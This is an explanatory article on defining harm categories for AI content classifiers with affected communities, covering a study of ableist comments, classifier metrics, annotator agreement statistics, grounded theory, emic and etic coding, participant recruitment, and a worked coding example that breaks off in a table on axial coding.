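# Using Grounded Theory with Affected Communities to Define Harm Categories for AI Content Classifiers

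## Harm categories, grounded theory, and insider and outsider coding

Social media platforms use content classifiers, programs that sort text into classes, to find harmful language in posts and comments, because there is far more text than human moderators could read. Each classifier works from a category scheme, which is a list of harm categories and the rules for telling them apart. A harm category is a named and defined class of harmful language, such as threats or slurs. Often a platform's policy staff or a group of researchers writes the scheme. Another option is to build it with the affected community, the people whom the language targets or harms, and to take the categories from their own readings of real posts. Grounded theory, a research method from sociology, offers a procedure for this.

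Who writes a harm category might matter, because someone who isn't disabled could easily take a comment like "Wow you're so brave for living with a DISABILITY" as kind. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) included this comment in a set of 200 that disabled people, non-disabled people and AI systems rated for harm. One disabled participant replied, "What choice do I have?" Another explained that most disabled people do not want pity, or encouragement for things that anyone does, like buying groceries.

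The comment contains no slur, threat or insult, so a scheme made up of those categories does not cover it. Google's Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Its identity-attack category covers "negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity". Read literally, neither definition fits a compliment. Disabled raters gave the 175 ableist comments in the set (those demeaning to disabled people) a mean toxicity of 7.07 on a ten-point scale. Perspective's mean was 3.34, that of Microsoft's Azure tool 3.39 and that of OpenAI's moderation tool 4.03. (The paper's running text has a lower pooled figure for the three, 2.46, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.) Perspective's identity-attack scores were lower than its toxicity scores. None of the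 three tools had a label for ableism.

Phutane and colleagues also came close to testing how a category's name affects ratings. They had four large language models from 2024 score every comment twice, once for toxicity and once for ableism. On the ableist comments, the models' mean score was 6.25 for toxicity and 7.19 for ableism, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores were 6.50 and 8.23. The disabled raters' scores were almost the same, at 7.07 for toxicity and 7.15 for ableism. They treated the two words as nearly equivalent, while the models detected harm when asked about ableism that they had missed when asked about toxicity.

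A category needs a definition as well as a name. The researchers gave their human raters definitions of both words but gave the models none. In one comment, the writer protested that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled raters gave the comment an ableism score of 1.33, while Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. Those models are long out of date, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but a classifier given a category without a definition is still likely to flag advocacy along with abuse.

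Disabled and non-disabled raters in this study differed less from each other than either group did from the toxicity classifiers. Non-disabled raters gave the ableist comments a mean toxicity of 6.01, about one point below the disabled raters and well above all three classifiers. That average mixes slurs with compliments, and the two groups may differ more on the compliments.

### How a classifier uses its categories

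Building a classifier usually starts with people called annotators, who assign labels to texts. They follow a codebook, a set of written instructions with definitions, examples and rules for hard cases. Engineers then train a model on the labelled texts, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model gives each new comment a score for each category, usually between 0 and 1, and the system flags the comment if a score is above a threshold chosen by the operator.

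Precision and recall measure how well the classifier's flags match the annotators' labels. Precision is the share of flagged comments that carry the label, and recall is the share of labelled comments that the classifier flags. Suppose annotators have read 10,000 comments and labelled 200 of them as patronising. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier flags 150 comments, and 120 of those carry the label, so precision is 120/150, or 0.80, and recall is 120/200, or 0.60. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.5, the classifier might flag 400 comments, 180 of them correctly, which would raise recall to 0.90 and lower precision to 0.45. The better threshold depends on how the platform handles flagged comments. A platform that deletes them automatically has more reason to want precision than one that sends them to a human.

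Phutane and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-4 reached a median precision of 83% on selected Reddit forums. Precision does not measure how many harmful comments the model missed, so it helps to know that number too.

Both measures also treat the labels as correct, so neither will show a gap in the category scheme. Suppose the codebook has no category for patronising praise. Annotators who follow it will mark the "so brave" comment as harmless. Training then teaches the model to pass such comments, and in testing each pass counts as a correct answer. Recall could be 1.00 on every category in the scheme even if the platform never flagged a patronising compliment. A broad category like toxicity may catch a few by accident, but no choice of threshold will reliably find the rest.

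Policy-conditioned classifiers make it easy to add a missing harm category once somebody has noticed the gap. These models take a written policy as input at the time of use and classify text according to it, so adding a category means editing a document instead of collecting thousands of new labels.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

If two careful people apply the same codebook and come out with different labels, the training data will be inconsistent. The obvious check is to count how often they agree. But two people who labelled at random would agree some of the time too, and if nearly every comment is harmless they would agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

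κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

Suppose two annotators label 100 comments as patronising or not patronising. Both say yes to 20 comments and no to 60, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.80. They disagree on the other 20, with each annotator alone saying yes to ten. Each therefore says yes 30% of the time and no 70% of the time, which makes chance agreement 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

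Many harm categories are rare. Suppose both annotators say yes to 2 comments, both say no to 90, and they disagree on the remaining 8, with each saying yes to 4. Raw agreement rises to 92%, but chance agreement rises more, to about 89%, so kappa drops to 0.29. Reporting only raw agreement would make the second codebook look better.

Members of Phutane and colleagues' team sorted ableist comments into implicit bias (microaggressions, invasive questions, patronising remarks) and explicit bias (slurs, threats), and reached a kappa of 0.59, which they call moderate. About 65% of the comments were labelled implicit. If the coders used the two labels in roughly that proportion, a kappa of 0.59 means they gave the same label to about 81 comments in 100.

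Cohen's kappa needs two annotators who both label every text. Large annotation projects rarely look like that; in the ableism study each participant rated at most ten of the 200 comments. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, handles any number of annotators and any pattern of missing labels. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement among annotators, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha estimates chance disagreement from the pooled labels of all annotators, whereas kappa uses how often each annotator chooses each label. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a ten-point scale a 7 against an 8 counts less than a 1 against a 9. With two annotators, simple labels and plenty of data, the two statistics are usually close.

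High agreement is no proof that a label is right. Two outsiders who both file the "so brave" comment under harmless agree perfectly.

### Grounded theory

Precision, recall and kappa all require an existing category scheme, and grounded theory is a way of developing one. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss developed the method and first used it in *Awareness of Dying* (1965), a study of dying patients. *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (Glaser, 1965) contrasts it with the standard practice of the time, in which an analyst who wanted to test a hypothesis coded all the relevant data first and then counted the evidence for it. In constant comparison, the analyst codes and analyzes the data at the same time, comparing each new incident with earlier ones in the same category and revising the category as differences accumulate.

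That paper became a chapter of the method's founding book, *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). In the book, Glaser and Strauss argued that sociologists had worried a great deal about testing theory and too little about "the discovery of theory from data". They held that a theory discovered this way fits the situations it describes and makes sense to laymen as well as to sociologists. Forty years later, Bryant and Charmaz (2007) remarked in *Grounded Theory Research* that the method had spread so widely that scholars could forget how recent it was.

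*Grounded Theory as a General Research Methodology* dates the break between the founders, Glaser and Strauss, to 1990, when Strauss and Juliet Corbin published *Basics of Qualitative Research*, a manual with more explicit procedures, including open and axial coding. Glaser's 1992 reply was subtitled *Emergence vs. Forcing*. He thought that the new procedures forced data into a ready-made shape and that the result was a different method, "full conceptual description". Kathy Charmaz later developed a third version, which she called constructivist. In her view, researchers construct categories from their dealings with participants and their own assumptions, rather than neutrally finding them in the data.

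Anyone writing harm categories faces this dispute. Some forcing is unavoidable, because a classifier needs a finite list of labels with boundaries and cannot be trained on a rich theory of what it is like to receive patronising comments. If, as Charmaz argues, the person coding helps to make the categories, then it also matters who that person is.

How others can check the result also matters. Corbin and Strauss (1990), in *Grounded Theory Research*, argued that the criteria for judging such work should fit its procedures, rather than being taken unchanged from quantitative science. The textbook *Cross Cultural Psychology*, which the psychologist John Berry co-wrote, is more critical. It calls validity "an Achilles heel of much qualitative research", because one researcher chooses, assesses and interprets the events, and nobody can rerun the process. It proposes using qualitative work mainly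 for discovery and quantitative work mainly for justification. That division suits classifiers rather well, because grounded theory can propose a category of patronising praise, and kappa can then be used to test whether people who had no part in the coding are able to apply it.

### Emic and etic

Linguists had faced a version of the insider problem with sounds. Phonetics describes all the sounds human speakers produce, using one notation for every language, while phonemics describes the differences that count for speakers of a particular language. English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as different sounds because "rip" and "lip" are different words. A Scot and a Londoner pronounce the /r/ in "great" differently, but English speakers treat it as the same sound. In 1954 the linguist Kenneth Pike shortened "phonetic" and "phonemic" to "etic" and "emic" and applied the terms to behaviour in general.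 Mostowlansky and Rota (2020), in *Emic and etic*, quote his definition of the pair as "two basic standpoints from which a human observer can describe human behavior".

An etic description uses an outside observer's distinctions to compare groups, while an emic description uses the distinctions that insiders draw, whether or not they could spell them out. Pike's example was a pair of identical statements in a parliament, one meant to advance a bill and the other to stall it, which look like the same act from outside. Similarly, "You're so brave" means something different when said to a firefighter than when said to a wheelchair user at the supermarket.

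Pike thought observers have to begin with etic categories and should then work out of them. He wrote that the first etic description gives way to a fully emic one "in principle, but probably never in practice" (quoted in Harris, 1976, *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*). The anthropologist Marvin Harris disagreed with this goal. In southern India, farmers told him they fed male and female calves alike, yet the males died far more often. Harris concluded that the farmers were culling male calves, for which they had little use, in a place where Hindu norms forbade slaughter. An account built only from the farmers' own distinctions would have missed this. An affected community could have similar blind spots, for instance about a pattern of harassment that is visible only across thousands of people's messages.

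Pike replied to this sort of argument that scientists are a community too, and that their etic categories are simply that community's emic view. According to Mostowlansky and Rota, Harris countered that scientific categories earn a special status because they make comparison and general theory possible. If Pike's view is applied to harmful language, a taxonomy written by experts is the insider scheme of policy staff and academics. On Harris's view, the taxonomy could have that special status if it works across groups, which researchers can test.

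Berry brought the distinction into psychology in 1969 and added the two terms that matter most for classifiers. One is the imposed etic, a set of concepts from the researcher's own culture applied elsewhere as if it were universal. Segall, Lonner and Berry (1998), in *Cross-Cultural Psychology as a Scholarly Discipline*, write that early studies applied Euro-American theories and tests this way far too often, and that the differences they found were mostly impossible to interpret. The same problem would arise if a classifier trained on American categories flagged half as many comments in Kenya as in the United States. Kenyans may be politer online, or their insults may take forms for which the scheme has no category, and researchers could not tell which from the flag count alone.

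A derived etic is a shared scheme that researchers reach by first coding each group in its own terms and then keeping what the results have in common. Berry, in *Imposed Etics—Emics—Derived Etics* (1989), presents the whole sequence as a way to handle the tension between studying one culture closely and comparing many. Its practical weakness, which *Cross Cultural Psychology* acknowledges, is that the literature offers little guidance on how to separate the emic from the etic in actual data.

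### Two separate choices

Discussions of emic and etic coding tend to conflate whether the categories come from data or prior theory with whether insiders or outsiders build them. Who builds the categories does not determine where they come from. Harris insisted that a description is emic or etic because of the procedure behind it, and an outsider can use an emic procedure by asking people what makes a difference to them.

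*Reflecting on the Tensions Between Emic and Etic Perspectives in Life History* (Olive, 2014) describes the reverse case. Olive, a gay man who had dropped out of college after coming out to his family, interviewed six lesbian, gay, bisexual and queer students about how they had got through their degrees. He expected that being gay would largely make him an insider. He also brought a five-stage model of sexual identity, drawn from theories of the 1970s and early 1980s, which closely matched his own life. The model's fourth stage is pride, but five of the six participants had never been through anything he could clearly call a pride stage. One summed up his friends' reaction to his coming out as "Who cares?" Olive concluded that he had mistaken an etic understanding for an emic one and imposed it on younger people.

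| | Insiders build the categories | Outsiders build the categories |
|---|---|---|
| From data | Disabled people code comments aimed at disabled people and group the codes | Non-disabled researchers code the same comments without a prior list |
| From prior theory | Olive reads younger students' lives through a stage model that fits his own | Policy staff write a toxicity scheme and annotators apply it |

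Outsiders can misread data even when they use grounded theory. A non-disabled team with no prior list of categories could sincerely code the "so brave" comment as "encouragement", and constant comparison would then lead them to code similar comments the same way. Interviews with the people who receive such comments would probably correct this, which is a reason to ask what material a team coded as well as who coded it.

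Real studies can also fit more than one cell. Phutane and colleagues analysed disabled people's explanations of ableism partly with terms from earlier taxonomies and partly by looking for whatever else came up. Two of the researchers independently coded 50 explanations, resolved their differences and wrote a codebook, and then one of them coded the rest. The study's 170 disabled participants supplied ratings, explanations and criticism of the models' answers, but the researchers defined the categories.

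## Choosing the community members and the material

Before anyone codes a post, the project team has to decide who counts as affected, how much say those people will have, how to find them and what they will read. These choices limit which harm categories the coding can produce. For example, if nobody in the group has ever received a patronising compliment and the posts contain none, the coding will not produce a category for such compliments.

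### Who counts as affected

The narrowest choice is the person who received the message. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) describes a 2021 cyberbullying study by Kim and colleagues, who compared the labels people gave their own posts with labels from third parties. The third parties were more conservative and less likely to pick up implicit references to bullying. Kim and colleagues argued that the original victim can supply context that even other victims of bullying lack. But each victim knows mainly their own case, so a scheme built from a few victims' accounts could turn one harasser's habits into a general category.

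Friends and neighbours share some of that context. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018), a study in Chicago, reviewed a tenth of the tweets on which social work students and community experts had disagreed. Most often, they disagreed because the experts recognised somebody in the picture and knew the person's reputation or gang, or knew that the person was dead or in prison. The students read a raised middle finger as aggressive, while the experts thought it neutral. The experts also knew which hand signs insult a particular gang. However, this knowledge is specific to one place, and neighbours may not be impartial in a feud.

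Advocates hear about many people's cases. According to *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (2025), Parker and Ruths argued in 2023 that computer scientists had become disconnected from affected communities and should involve groups that combat hate speech, because those groups understand its effects better. But advocates often bring a vocabulary from campaigns and policy documents, and they can impose it on the data much as Olive imposed his stage model on younger students.

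Some professionals see the content daily without being its targets. Outreach workers in Chicago search social media for signs of impending violence so they can intervene, and fact-checkers stood in for communities in the XTREMESPEECH dataset. These professionals see far more posts than any one target does, but they look for what their job requires.

The affected community also includes people whose posts a classifier wrongly flags. Chance and Chang, in *Re-imagining Virtual Communities*, studied Black Twitter, an informal network of Black users, where many people use the n-word to express camaraderie. They ran about 1,700 tweets containing the word through Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. Replacing the word's vowel with an asterisk, and changing nothing else, cut the "identity attack" score by 30.7% on average. A team that consults only people who have had the slur used against them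 might well write a category that also treats friendly uses as attacks.

Direct targets and those around them are probably the best people to start with when looking for new categories. Advocates and professionals can then say whether a pattern is common or limited to a few cases.

### How much say they have

Community members can take part in a project without influencing its decisions. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) place participation on a scale with four modes: consult, include, collaborate and own. They drew on earlier scales such as Sherry Arnstein's ladder of civic participation, which has "citizen control" at the top. In the consult mode, people state preferences and somebody else decides what to do with them, while in the own mode, people shape both the process and its result.

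In work on harm categories, the ladder has roughly these rungs:

| Role | What the community member does | What to look for in a methods section |
|---|---|---|
| Informant | Describes experiences or explains reactions | Interviews or a survey, after which "we" coded the answers |
| Consultant on slang | Explains words, people and places | Members answered questions while researchers labelled |
| Annotator | Applies a finished scheme | Members received guidelines and training, and the paper reports their agreement |
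| Co-analyst | Creates, merges and rejects categories | Members coded before a codebook existed, and the paper names categories they changed |

*Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (Chang, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the consultant's role. Social work researchers labelled 4,936 tweets by Gakirah Barnes, a deceased Chicago gang member, and by people in her circle and demographic. Local young people explained the slang and later helped settle disputed labels. The researchers had marked insults, threats, bragging, hypervigilance and challenges to authority separately, and the team then merged all five into one category, Aggression. So the young people could influence how a given tweet was labelled, while the research team decided to group bragging with threats.

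Helping with disputed labels is also of limited use because there were few disputes to settle. Two annotators read each of 3,000 tweets, and their agreement before any discussion, measured by kappa, was 0.94 for Aggression and 0.83 for Loss, the category for grief. If both annotators misread a tweet in the same way, nobody flagged it for a second look.

Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, had community members work as annotators, with some opportunity to challenge the labelling scheme. The researchers built a dataset of online gender-based violence in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili, taking the harm categories from international guidelines and earlier datasets. Two women per language labelled the posts, and a third, more experienced woman settled disagreements. After each of the first two batches, the annotators met the researchers to discuss where their labels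 had differed. They found that the guidelines did not cover men insulted with slurs for women. The group agreed to mark such posts as gendered but, in most cases, not as gender-based violence, and they relabelled the earlier posts. The annotators had thus changed how an existing category was applied. The paper calls its approach "community-led", which fairly describes how the team gathered posts but not where the categories came from.

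*The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss et al., 2023) came closer to co-analysis, with a labelling scheme written by insiders who were also researchers. Uli is a browser tool that hides abusive posts from the people they target, and its dataset covers Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. After interviews and focus groups with activists, four members of the research team who identify as marginalised genders spent three months reducing a long list of abuse types to two labels. Outside activists then began annotating, and their disagreements led the team to split one of the labels.

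Only a co-analyst can say that two categories are the same or that a category should not exist. Members in lesser roles work with distinctions somebody else has drawn, even when they are good at the work. The most revealing detail in a methods section is therefore when members joined. If the list of labels already existed, they were annotators at most, however the paper's title describes them. Benjamin-Thomas, Corrado and colleagues found that "participation" is used just as loosely in participatory action research, where it can mean anything from a full part in the study to supplying data, even though the tradition is committed to equal involvement.

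Full co-analysis seems to be rare in AI. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 papers on participatory AI projects of all kinds. Project leads chose the participants in 74 of them, and only 8 projects involved participants in shaping the system's scope and purpose. Community members took part from beginning to end in 3 projects. None of the projects let participants rule out using AI. One practitioner told the researchers, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". The papers date from 2023 or earlier, so practice may have improved since then.

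There is some evidence that people without social science training can help to analyse data with grounded theory. *The Analysis of Qualitative Data With Peer Researchers*, by Schaefer and Bär, describes a health project called ElfE ("Parents Asking Parents"), in which parents did this. Untrained parents could take an active part in the coding because it proceeds in steps and stays close to concrete data, though other parts of the method were harder to share. ElfE is one project on a different subject, but sorting posts about oneself is hardly more technical. *Reflections on inclusive approaches to research co-design and participant-led analysis* finds the assumption that analysis takes training even in policies that favour co-production, where rigour and practicality serve as reasons for leaving communities out.

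Bhandari offers a different defence, arguing that annotators need not share the targets' background if the codebook is precise enough to leave little to judgement. This may be true of applying a codebook, at least when the text alone is enough to decide the label, but it is not a reason to exclude insiders from writing one. The Chicago disagreements also suggest that even applying a codebook can require local knowledge, because no codebook can list everyone in the neighbourhood who has died.

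### Finding people

An open survey reaches the most people for the least money. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) used university mailing lists, Slack and Discord channels, and social media to recruit English-speaking adults who identified as LGBTQ+. The 295 who consented answered questions such as "What general anti-LGBTQ+ stereotypes or biases have harmed you?", with separate questions about gender identity, sexual or romantic orientation, and the intersection of the two. The survey's definition of harm ranged from emotional discomfort to violence and lost income.

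The researchers read all the answers and coded the main ways people had suffered discrimination, which produced 182 distinct statements. From these they generated 45,540 pairs of sentences, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". The pairs form a benchmark of bias in language models, not a classifier. The benchmark measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, and 50% would mean no overall preference. Twenty models averaged 66.5%. The respondents were informants on the ladder of roles, since the researchers turned their answers into statements.

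The sample was lopsided, as one would expect from its recruitment channels. Of the 185 people who gave their age, 146 were under 30 and three were 50 or older. Five of the 228 who gave their race or ethnicity were Black and four were Native American. About three-quarters of those who named a country lived in the United States. The survey excluded minors because including them would have required involving their parents. Felkner and colleagues acknowledge all this. The age skew matters for a category scheme because an older gay man may remember kinds of abuse that a 22-year-old on Discord has never encountered, and three respondents aged 50 or older are unlikely to cover them.

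Focus groups are slower, but participants can correct one another. In *First Ask Then Act (FATA)*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues propose starting with focus groups. Small groups from the target community discuss the kind of language in question with a moderator, and the researchers then survey a larger number of people about the points that emerge. They collect posts only after the survey, using the answers to choose search terms and sources, design the annotation scheme and decide who should annotate. Researchers usually collect posts first and ask people about them afterwards, if at all.

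The proposal is sensible, but Ferrando and colleagues had not yet tried it on a full case. They planned to begin with reclaimed slurs in several languages. They warn that researchers may unintentionally cherry-pick the groups or recruit from their own social bubble. They also note that people with no interest in the topic won't answer, and that those who do may give answers that make them look good. The proposal leaves open who turns the discussions into categories, so a team could follow every step and still treat the community only as informants.

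Community organisations can supply people who already trust one another and know the subject. Zhang and colleagues found their annotators through such groups in Jordan, Kenya and Francophone West Africa. Paid crowdworking platforms are faster, since a researcher can filter workers by identity and start within days. *ModelCitizens* (2025) recruited 828 annotators in the United States and asked whether posts would be toxic to the group each one targeted. The posts came from Toxigen, a collection that covers 13 identity groups. *ModelCitizens* kept eight of these groups because they are likely to meet abuse online in North America and because the Prolific platform had plenty of workers from them. Recruiting this way will tend to leave out groups with few members on Prolific, which may need their own harm categories just as much.

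All these routes can still be extractive. Chance and Chang argue that AI researchers often treat Black Twitter and similar networks as "mere data sources rather than as communities". People who post publicly have accepted Twitter's terms, but they have not agreed to have their jokes shown out of context on a research poster. Chance and Chang want community members involved at every stage, and they say that hiring one insider researcher is not enough because no one person represents the whole community. For closed groups, they would give the group's leaders control of the data. They take this idea from Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves.

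Their seven-point checklist is less demanding than the argument behind it. They consider four of the points the bare minimum for any researcher: aggregate data with care, don't guess users' demographics, anonymise, and state one's own position. A researcher could do all four without speaking to anyone in the community. The checklist also includes interviews and surveys, but not as part of the minimum, because they require money and institutional support. Leaving them out of the minimum is realistic, but researchers who meet only the minimum cannot claim that their categories come from the community.

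### Choosing the texts

Abuse is too rare for random sampling to be a practical way to find it. Zhang and colleagues checked an existing representative sample of 45,000 posts from Kenya and found 17 that counted as gender-based violence, or about one in 2,600. Projects can't ask volunteers to read thousands of posts to find each example, so they all filter their material, and the filter affects which categories the coders can find.

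Posts that members have encountered themselves are the closest to what the community experiences. Zhang and colleagues' partner organisations ran tiplines on WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook Messenger, to which people could forward abuse. Use varied a lot between regions, and the team had to supplement the collection with keyword searches on X. Tiplines are also biased, because people forward what they already recognise as abuse and may never send remarks so routine that their targets have stopped noticing them.

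Keyword search collects many posts with little effort, and community partners can improve the list of words. But the list assumes a theory of what harm looks like, and grounded theory is supposed to start without one. Keyword search also misses posts like "Wow you're so brave", which contains no word that anyone would search for, and respelled words unless somebody has thought of the respelling. Chance and Chang could search for the version of the n-word with an asterisk because one of them takes part in Black Twitter and knew the convention.

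Arora and colleagues reduced this problem by combining several filters. They collected about 1.3 million tweets that contained slurs suggested by activists, came from accounts known for abuse, or replied to prominent women. Replies can be abusive without containing a listed slur, although the replies a famous journalist receives may differ from those a schoolteacher receives. The team then scored the tweets with existing abuse classifiers and, for English and Hindi, drew posts from all ten score bands. Using only high-scoring posts would have shown the activists only the abuse that classifiers could already detect.

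Recalled experiences, such as those used in WinoQueer, can include abuse that moderators have deleted or that happened offline, but people tend to recall memorable incidents rather than common ones. Their accounts are also already partly coded. For example, a respondent who writes that people call trans women predators has summarised many remarks under one heading, whereas grounded theory needs the remarks themselves. A classifier also needs examples of harmless posts that resemble harmful ones, which recall can't supply because people don't remember such posts.

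Bhandari also suggests using generated text when keyword search cannot find enough examples of a type of content, such as hateful sarcasm. OpenAI's GPT-3 generated the Toxigen statements, for example. Generated text can help test a category, but it is a poor source for discovering one because it contains a model's imitation of abuse rather than abuse that someone received.

Whatever the source, coders need to know who is speaking to whom. Arora and colleagues replaced all user names before annotation, and each annotator then imagined a different sender and recipient, which caused some of their disagreements. Chance and Chang list anonymity as a minimum protection, which conflicts with the coders' need for context. A short neutral note, such as "a stranger replying to a politician", might provide enough context while keeping users anonymous.

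### Pay, distress and who speaks for the rest

Coding abusive posts is work that can hurt the person doing it. Five or six people labelled the English posts for Uli, making about 10,400 readings, or between 1,700 and 2,100 each. Arora and colleagues paid by the post, let people skip questions or leave at any time, and named all the annotators as co-authors except one who asked for anonymity. Sixteen of the original twenty annotators stayed to the end. The team found little guidance on what to pay experts for such work. Paying by the post suits annotation, but co-analysts may spend their most useful hour arguing over a single post, so an hourly rate that covers meetings would suit them better.

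Zhang and colleagues required training before annotation began, in which a content moderation researcher taught the women to recognise signs of trauma and limit their exposure. They also used active learning, in which a model selects the posts whose labels would improve it most, partly so that annotators had fewer to read. Active learning helps once a scheme exists, but at the discovery stage there is no model to select posts, so the main protections are smaller batches and the freedom to stop. Even so, some people will reasonably decline, and the scheme will then lack the views of those whom the abuse hurts most.

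A more basic objection is that organised advocates may not speak for everyone else. Most of the Uli annotators lived in large cities such as Delhi and Chennai, and nearly all were active in research or campaigning on gender and sexuality. Even a small group of similar people can disagree in ways that a single spokesperson would hide. Chance and Chang surveyed twelve Black social media users aged 22 to 27. Five did not use the n-word themselves, eleven thought other in-group members could if they chose, and the respondents disagreed about whether the word belongs to African Americans or to the whole African diaspora.

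Advocates have heard from many people who would never answer a survey. Organisations can also recruit people from varied backgrounds. For example, at least a third of the Uli annotators identified with vulnerable religious or caste groups, including Muslims and Dalits (the caste group once called "untouchable"). Grounded theory does not need a proportional sample, because analysts choose later participants and texts to fill gaps in the categories.

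These replies are convincing for discovering categories. If an activist points out a kind of abuse that nobody had named, other people can look at the posts and judge whether it is there. The replies are weaker for deciding how broad a category should be. The activists whom Arora and colleagues interviewed accepted some over-flagging, which is reasonable for a filter on one's own screen, but a user whose harmless post is removed from a platform might disagree. Teams should therefore show the draft scheme to community members outside the organisations before anyone trains a classifier on it, and they could adapt the survey stage of First Ask Then Act to do this.

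## Open and axial coding, step by step

Coding can begin as soon as the group has a few posts to read. Corbin and Strauss treat early analysis as part of the foundation of grounded theory, because coders use what they notice in the first material to decide what to look for next. In practice, coders move back and forth between the stages instead of finishing one before starting another.

In this invented example, three disabled people (a wheelchair user, a blind man and a woman with chronic pain) are coding eight comments of a kind that disabled people receive online. The comments are also invented, and are deliberately mild.

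### Open coding

In open coding, the coders read the material line by line and attach a short label, called a code, to each thing that happens in it. Corbin and Strauss, for example, use the code "pacing" for a patient who spreads activities over the morning and rests between shaving and bathing. The code describes what the patient is doing rather than repeating the patient's words, so the coders can use it again when somebody else does the same thing in another way.

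Beginners tend to write summaries instead. Kelle's review of the method's internal disputes, *"Emergence" vs. "Forcing" of Empirical Data?* (2005), reports that Strauss noticed this in his students. For the comment "You did your own shopping? Amazing!", a summary would be "says shopping is amazing", which fits only that comment. The wheelchair user suggests "gold star", because the comment reminds her of a teacher rewarding a small child. Grounded theorists call a code in a participant's own words an in vivo code. This one preserves the feeling of being treated like a child, which an outsider's code such as "encouragement" would lose.

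These are the eight invented comments and the codes that the group gives them on a first reading:

| Comment | Sender and recipient | First code |
|---|---|---|
| "You did your own shopping? Amazing!" | Stranger to a wheelchair user | gold star |
| "You took the bus by yourself? Good for you!" | Stranger to a blind man | gold star |
| "You finished your degree? Amazing!" | Friend to a wheelchair user | gold star |
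| "But you don't look disabled." | Colleague to a woman with chronic pain | you don't look it |
| "I saw you stand up. Is the chair just for show?" | Neighbour to a wheelchair user | caught standing |
| "You managed the stairs last week, so why do you need the lift?" | Colleague to a woman with chronic pain | caught standing |
| "Have you tried yoga? It worked for my cousin." | Stranger to a woman with chronic pain | the yoga cure |
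| "Whenever I feel like complaining, I think of you." | Acquaintance to a blind man | someone's reminder |

Open coding can easily produce too much material. Kelle quotes a group of junior researchers who tried to approach their interviews with no preconceptions. They decided that "everything counts", coded every marginal incident, discussed each one at length and ended up with more than they could handle. The three coders could limit this problem by asking the same question of every comment, "What would it be like to get this?", and coding only what helps answer it.

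### Constant comparison and memos

When the coders compare the comments coded "gold star", the wheelchair user objects that the one about the degree doesn't belong with the one about shopping. Both senders wrote "Amazing!", but she would be pleased to hear it about a degree. The group therefore splits the code in two, keeping "gold star" for praise of everyday tasks and using "well done" for ordinary congratulations. Corbin and Strauss regard this kind of subdivision as one of the main ways comparison makes concepts more precise.

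The group also compares codes with each other. The woman with chronic pain says that "you don't look it" and "caught standing" both leave her having to produce evidence. Nobody can think of a comment for which separating the two codes would be useful, so they merge them as "having to prove it".

The coders record their reasons in memos, which are working notes about the codes. One might read:

> Is "gold star" about the task or about who is praising? Both of our examples come from strangers, and the degree comment came from a friend. We need to find friends who praise shopping and strangers who praise degrees.

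Corbin and Strauss want analysts to write memos from the first coding session to the end of the project, since those who skip them lose much of the conceptual detail. If a memo also names the people who proposed and opposed merging categories, readers can check whether community members or researchers made the decision.

### Theoretical sampling

The coders then look for the particular comments specified in the memo. This is theoretical sampling, in which the analysis so far determines what they collect next. Glaser and Strauss chose hospital wards this way for their study of dying. They began with wards where patients were barely aware of their condition, such as one for premature babies. They then went to intensive care, where staff expected death and it was often quick, to a cancer ward, where it tended to be slow, and to an emergency service, where it was quick and unexpected.

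Corbin and Strauss stress that the analyst samples incidents rather than people, and wants the concepts to be representative, not the participants. In the invented example, the coders find a sister who writes "Look at you, making toast!" and a stranger who congratulates a wheelchair racer on a marathon. The toast comment still grates and the marathon comment doesn't, so the task being praised seems to matter more than the relationship between the two people.

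The coders also found a post by a woman who had just taken the bus alone for the first time since losing her sight, to which a stranger replied, "Good for you!" The blind man disliked getting the same reply about the same task, but he thinks she would welcome it because she had presented the trip as an achievement. The coders probably would not have found this distinction by reading more comments at random.

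They also look for harmless comments that resemble "having to prove it". One is "Are the stairs all right today, or shall we take the lift?" It mentions the same stairs and lift, but it leaves the decision to the woman with chronic pain.

However, a sample chosen this way can't show how common anything is. If half of the final collection is patronising compliments, that is because the coders looked for them.

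### Axial coding

Open coding leaves a pile of codes, and axial coding relates them to one another. Strauss and Corbin's manual of 1990 supplies a set of headings for this, which they call the coding paradigm. The full version separates several kinds of condition and context, but analysts often reduce it to four parts: the conditions under which something happens, the phenomenon itself, the actions people take in response, and the consequences. The invented coders might fill it in like this:

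| | Gold star | Having to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The recipient is visibly disabled and mentions an everyday task | The disability is invisible or varies from day to day |
| Phenomenon | Someone treats the task as a feat | Someone treats one observation as evidence against the disability |
| Actions | The recipient says thank you, makes a joke or stops posting about daily life | The recipient explains her medical history or goes without the lift |
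| Consequences | A conversation about shopping becomes one about disability | The recipient loses privacy or access |

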